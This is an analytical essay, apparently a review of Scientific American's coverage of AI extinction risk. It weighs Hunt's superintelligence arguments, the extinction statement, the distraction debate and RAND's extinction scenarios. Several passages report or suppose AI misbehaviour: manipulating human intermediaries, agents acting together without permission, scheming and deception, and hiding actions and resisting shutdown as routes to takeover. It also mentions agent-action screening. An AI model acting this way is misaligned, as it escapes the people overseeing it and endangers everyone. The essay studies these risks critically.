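Hunt also quoted a Microsoft team as having seen "sparks of advanced general intelligence" in GPT-4. The title of their paper has "artificial", not "advanced". This slip is small, since Hunt correctly quoted their view that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete AGI. Hunt's bigger mistake was to say that this view rested mainly on standardised tests such as the bar exam. Those scores were OpenAI's, and the reported bar exam percentile was inflated. The Microsoft researchers relied mostly on new tasks of their own. The most famous, which Musser described in the podcast, was to draw a unicorn in a graphics programming language.

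To support the second premise, Hunt cited AlphaZero, a Google program that learned chess in nine hours by playing millions of games against itself. Hunt wrote that an AGI would improve itself "in the same way". But AlphaZero improved at chess without getting better at designing itself. Its engineers had written the learning method, which stayed the same throughout. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result, so it was immediately clear whether a change had helped. Someone trying to build a more intelligent AI has no measure like that and must run slow, expensive experiments. AlphaZero does show that a machine can quickly surpass the best humans where feedback is reliable and easy to get, as it is in some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster.

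Hunt's third premise depends mostly on how Hunt defined superintelligence. Hunt first defined it as the ability to surpass people in a broad range of activities, then wrote a few paragraphs later that anticipating and neutralising every defence "is what it means to be superintelligent". The second definition is far stronger, and Hunt didn't argue that it follows from the first. Hunt also wrote that expecting people to control such a system is like expecting a newborn to beat a grandmaster at chess. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas the builders of an AI choose what it can reach and what it may do, and a weaker player with a big enough head start can win. Nobody knows how big a head start people would need, and that uncertainty is a better argument for caution than Hunt's certainty that people would lose.

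Hunt gave two very different figures for the speed of a superintelligence, with no basis for either. He predicted that it would do in about one second what takes 100 engineers a year or more. At 2,000 working hours a year, that makes it at least 720 million times faster than one engineer. Later in the essay, he described the AI as thinking "a million times faster than us".

### The fact-checker and consciousness

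The fourth premise had drawn an objection before publication. In *The Specter of Conscious Machines* (2023), dated 29 May in Splice Today, Kenneth Silber described fact-checking an opinion piece by Hunt. Silber didn't name the outlet, but it was almost certainly *Scientific American*, because the sentences Silber quoted appear in the magazine's essay and Silber (2017) mentions an earlier commission from its sister publication, *Scientific American Mind*.

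Hunt had argued that consciousness was irrelevant, since a nuclear bomb can kill millions without it. Silber said the comparison was insufficient. A bomb is dangerous because people may set it off, but it can't outwit them into doing so, and outwitting people was what Hunt feared from AI. After some rewriting, the published version adds that an AI might cause nuclear explosions, more probably through "manipulated human intermediaries" than directly. This explains how the bombs might go off but doesn't answer Silber's question of why manipulation needs no consciousness.

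Silber suspected that wanting things does require experience, since hardly anyone would accept a promotion, a raise and dinners with glamorous partners on condition that they spend the rest of their life in a dreamless coma. The example shows that people value experience, but a chess program pursues checkmate without any, which is also the reply to Shermer. Manipulation doesn't seem to need consciousness either, since ChatGPT swayed people's moral judgements in the study Bushwick had cited in April. So Hunt was probably right on this point, though the bomb was a poor example.

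Silber thought a fact-checker's job was to catch factual errors and omissions, and accepted that an unconvincing argument could stand as opinion. The misquoted title and the misdescribed survey were factual errors, but both were published.

### Safety research and the pace of self-improvement

After OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, Hunt went further in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, arguing that safety research itself was making things worse. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had written that people cannot fully understand or predict even present systems. On this argument, any safeguard will work only with some probability, and a superintelligence will find whatever hole remains. Safety work gives companies an excuse to carry on, in the hope that someone will find the answer in time.

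Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relied on, didn't accept the conclusion. He guessed that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AGI from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Hunt thought one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Neither explained how they got their numbers, but the value of the research depends almost entirely on them, because with everyone's survival at stake, an extra percentage point is worth a great deal and an extra trillionth very little.

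Hunt's claim also assumes that companies would slow down without safety research. They had ignored the pause letter, and Hunt offered no evidence that they would have behaved differently with fewer safety researchers. And if the control problem has no solution, as Hunt wrote, it calls for a permanent ban rather than a pause for a "collective debate." Surprisingly, Hunt now thought the more likely near-term danger was people using advanced AI for malicious ends, a concession close to what Bushwick had said in May.

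The forecast of self-improvement has held up better than the argument for it. In May 2023 Hunt thought AI would be able to improve itself within "a few years", and perhaps already could. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1 per cent earlier that year, and collaborates with people on more than 90 per cent (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). About 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude also got better at choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched or beat the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

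Hunt had predicted improvement "with no human intervention". That has not happened at Anthropic, where Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, which is far short of the overnight explosion in Hunt's second essay. The company also screens every action before its agents carry it out. That August it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion actions, or about one in 47,000. An AI that had already thought of every defence would not be stopped so often, but these systems are not superintelligent, and the count can't include anything the screening missed.

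Anthropic has since moved closer to Hunt's conclusion. The Decoder reported that the company wants the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development, and warns that rare faults in an AI's goals could multiply if AI systems build their successors. Others would have to be able to verify such a pause, and Anthropic has not stopped its own work.

### Hinton since 2023

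Hinton has become more worried. In April 2025 he said that AI had developed even faster than he expected (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). That August, Fortune (2025) reported his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity once superintelligence exists. This is a personal judgement, not a calculation. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

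Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported that in October 2026 Hinton replied to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions, and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In November he said that people might have been better off never developing AI. According to Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, he also warned of a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. People will be able to check that forecast by the end of 2027, unlike his odds of extinction. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that he was pleased Anthropic was warning people about its own technology.

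*Scientific American* does not appear to have covered these later statements. Hunt's second essay did quote Hinton as a credible voice for the view that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Hunt quoted Hinton's sentence about bad actors misusing AI.

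## July 2023 to 2025: essays that weighed the extinction statement

### One sentence and the people who signed it

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, consists of a short preamble and one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In the preamble, the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared this concern. The signatories gave no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, which probably made it easier for so many of them to agree.

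More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to Roose (2023) in that day's *New York Times* report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, which also included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Some signatories, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, had no obvious AI product to sell.

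Within days, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he regretted signing the statement. He was surprised by headlines in the *New York Times* and on the BBC about a risk of extinction, because he didn't think AI posed one. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". His complaint is only partly fair, since the statement used the word "extinction", and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to it. But his case is a good reason not to treat all 350 signatures as predictions of extinction.

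### Past deaths and future risk

Nir Eisikovits rejected the comparison that had persuaded Schneier to sign. In *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay from The Conversation that *Scientific American* reprinted in July 2023, he pointed out that COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people and that the atomic bombs had probably killed more than 200,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He wrote that AI was "simply nowhere near gaining the ability to do this kind of damage".

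The signatories were worried about what future AI might do, which past death tolls don't measure. By Eisikovits's figures, COVID-19 was about 35 times as deadly as the two bombs, yet few people would call nuclear war the smaller threat, because they fear wars that could still happen. Eisikovits reasoned the same way when he cited the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon at an enemy.

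His better argument was that existing programs carried out specific tasks and were far from being able to plan the steps needed to shut down a city's traffic lights so that nobody else could get to a popular restaurant. He wrote that they also lacked access to the infrastructure. This was a fair description of AI in July 2023, but it would no longer reassure readers if AI gained that ability or access.

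In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge, argued that when a danger has no track record, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

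Price suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone. Even at that rate, a single gamble with 8 billion lives has an expected death toll of 800. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, because airlines repeat flights millions of times and nobody can say what counts as one flight in AI development. But a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be 100,000 times that limit.

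The weak point is the probabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of the chance of catastrophe that ranged from 10–25 per cent (Dario Amodei of Anthropic) to 99.99 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). Yann LeCun thought catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Price answered this kind of objection by saying that decision makers often have only rough expert judgement. Guesses this poor can't establish that the risk is high or that it is as low as one in 10 million, and people who want to dismiss it need a figure about that low.

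Eisikovits thought the real danger was "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He argued that people who let algorithms decide whom to hire, who gets a loan and what to watch will get worse at judging for themselves. Recommendation engines will make happy accidents rarer, and if ChatGPT puts an end to writing assignments, universities will lose a way of teaching students to think critically. This is plausible, since skills fade without practice, but he gave no measurements, so he held his own worry to a lower standard of evidence than the signatories'. The two worries are also connected, because people who have lost the habit of judging will be poor supervisors of powerful AI.

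### The distraction argument

Eisikovits mentioned at the end that fear of a cataclysm obscures subtler harms. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had made that her main criticism on the day of the statement. In a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and bias, and that the public should pull off the mask, like Scooby-Doo.

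That August, in *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype*, Bender and Hanna argued that companies were using pseudoscientific reports to point regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They wrote that AI was already contributing to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. Management software was helping employers cheat workers out of wages, and poorly paid contractors were doing the often traumatic work of labelling toxic material. Bender and Hanna wanted policymakers to rely on independent research into such harms.

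They described the signatories as "hundreds of industry leaders", which helped their argument but did not fit the list as well. An accusation of self-interest has some force against the head of an AI company, but much less against a climate scientist or Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely.

The February 2024 print issue of Scientific American carried a revised version with the same central claim, under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Much of the revision was minor editing. The print text calls Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board had briefly dismissed in the meantime, "embattled" and no longer names him as a signatory. It also shortens "science-fiction maneuver" to "maneuver". The revision introduced a mistake by calling ChatGPT a "language-learning model". The most substantial cut removed the concentration of data and computing power, AI's harm to the climate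 and damage to the welfare state from the list of harms at the end.

The usual reply is that governments can deal with both kinds of danger. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thought it would be reckless either to prioritise present harms exclusively or to ignore them, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Price added that the same regulators will have to handle both, and that decisions about today's systems limit what people can do about later ones.

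Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into premises and found most of them unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does. Politicians did not abandon present harms either. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. It concedes that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

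### Testing whether people are distracted

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument and cited Bender and Hanna's essay as a source of it. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its present harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*.

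If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, participants who read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference between the two groups, first in the experiment that introduced each question and then in the final experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First experiment to ask | Final experiment |
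|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not recur in the larger experiment. As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. People in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

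This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about bias or lost jobs. But Bender and Hanna were mostly worried about regulators and research, and a survey taken straight after reading can't show where a government spends its money. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper is broader than their results. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves open whether extinction talk affects funding, expertise and the choice of what to regulate, and nobody has shown that it does.

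Some of the harms are easy to confirm. Deepfakes became enough of a problem for California to legislate against them. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline over biased output that its chief executive called "unacceptable". The evidence is weaker for wage theft by software and for staff being rehired on lower pay to correct a machine's work. Bender and Hanna gave no figures for either, so it is hard to say how common they were or whether they have grown. Whether these harms are real doesn't depend on whether extinction is a fantasy, so the critics could be right about every present harm and still be wrong about what AI will be able to do.

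### Reasoning and planning by 2026

Bender and Hanna were far too confident on that question. They wrote that language models had no understanding of their own text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers at random. They also dismissed OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, because the company kept the data secret, so nobody could check the claim.

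A famous unsolved problem avoids that objection, because the data contains no solution to copy. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers in which its AI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. The proof checker Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

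*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, by the mathematician Kim Morrison (2026), called the conjecture the last great problem of geometric topology. The AI produced two proofs, and the one that Lean has not yet checked follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop. The AI built on human ideas, as mathematicians do, but a toy that answers at random could not have produced these proofs. Whether such a system understands anything is a separate question, and it matters less to a regulator than what the system can do.

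Eisikovits's claim about planning is also out of date. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. In a summary published by beSpacific that August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's investigators also described OpenAI agents that had acted together for several days without permission. The change was easy to miss even in 2025, when Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reported "no signs" of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023.

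But better planning does not give AI the power to end civilisation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control, as Axios reported. To do that, an AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Eisikovits was right about the AI of 2023 and may still be right about the scale of damage AI can do, though the planning ability that AI was "far from" having arrived about three years later.

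### Whether AI could kill everyone

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, which Scientific American published online on 6 May 2025, Michael Vermeer described his RAND study of whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside what it would want. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human being, not the collapse of civilisation. Vermeer dated the extinction statement to 2024 instead of 2023, and the error remained when the essay appeared in print that September.

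The team thought that nuclear weapons would fail to kill everyone. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people would be too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not contaminate all the farmland.

Disease was more dangerous. Vermeer considered a pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of people:

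survivors = 8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

He thought a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of people to leave only 4,000. A single pathogen seems unlikely to do that, but three diseases that each kill 99 per cent, independently of one another, would leave only about 8,000 people. Vermeer's team concluded that a combination of pathogens probably could be made almost completely lethal, and that the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. The 800,000 survivors would also be badly placed, with about 100 left in a city of a million.

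Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the plastic people produce each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange this without international monitors noticing.

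According to the magazine's subheading, "a little math" would show that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". The arithmetic is reassuring about a single disease, but Vermeer found two of the three routes to extinction plausible. His team's underlying report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, was less comforting than the essay. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quoted the team as calling the gases "a true extinction threat" that might falsify their hypothesis, though they were unsure how AI would help bring it about. They also noted that an attacker might combine methods, such as aiming nuclear weapons at the survivors of a plague.

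Vermeer listed four things that an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

If an AI lacked any one of the four capabilities, Vermeer wrote, the attempt would fail. His argument resembles the series of conditions that Shermer borrowed from Winfield, but Vermeer was more open to the idea that all of them could be met. He thought someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally", and mentioned that developers had already seen AI capable of scheming and deception.

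The first requirement is open to dispute. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, describes an AI that remakes the environment for its own purposes and kills people out of indifference. Such an AI could cause extinction without wanting to if its goal didn't include human survival.

The Existential Risk Observatory attacked the fourth in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that had taken power this way could keep people working for as long as it needed them, much as Hinton had imagined them running the power stations. The comparison leaves out the German army already in the Netherlands, and an AI would need some equivalent. Taking control also isn't the same as causing extinction.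 But it would give an AI time, which it mostly lacks in the RAND scenarios, and the arithmetic about survivors doesn't apply to a takeover.

Vermeer opposed shutting AI development down as a precaution, arguing that this makes sense "only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI". That doesn't follow, since a patient can badly want a new drug and still want it tested first. Extinction would permanently end the benefits that a pause would only delay, so the choice depends on how likely extinction is and how much a delay would reduce that risk. Vermeer's team had been sceptical of such estimates and he offered none, so he had no estimate of the risk to weigh against the benefits.

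His own proposals avoid the problem because they are worth doing whatever the odds. He wanted fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety, which Hunt had called counterproductive. Most of these would also help against a human attacker, who could supply the objective that an AI might lack.
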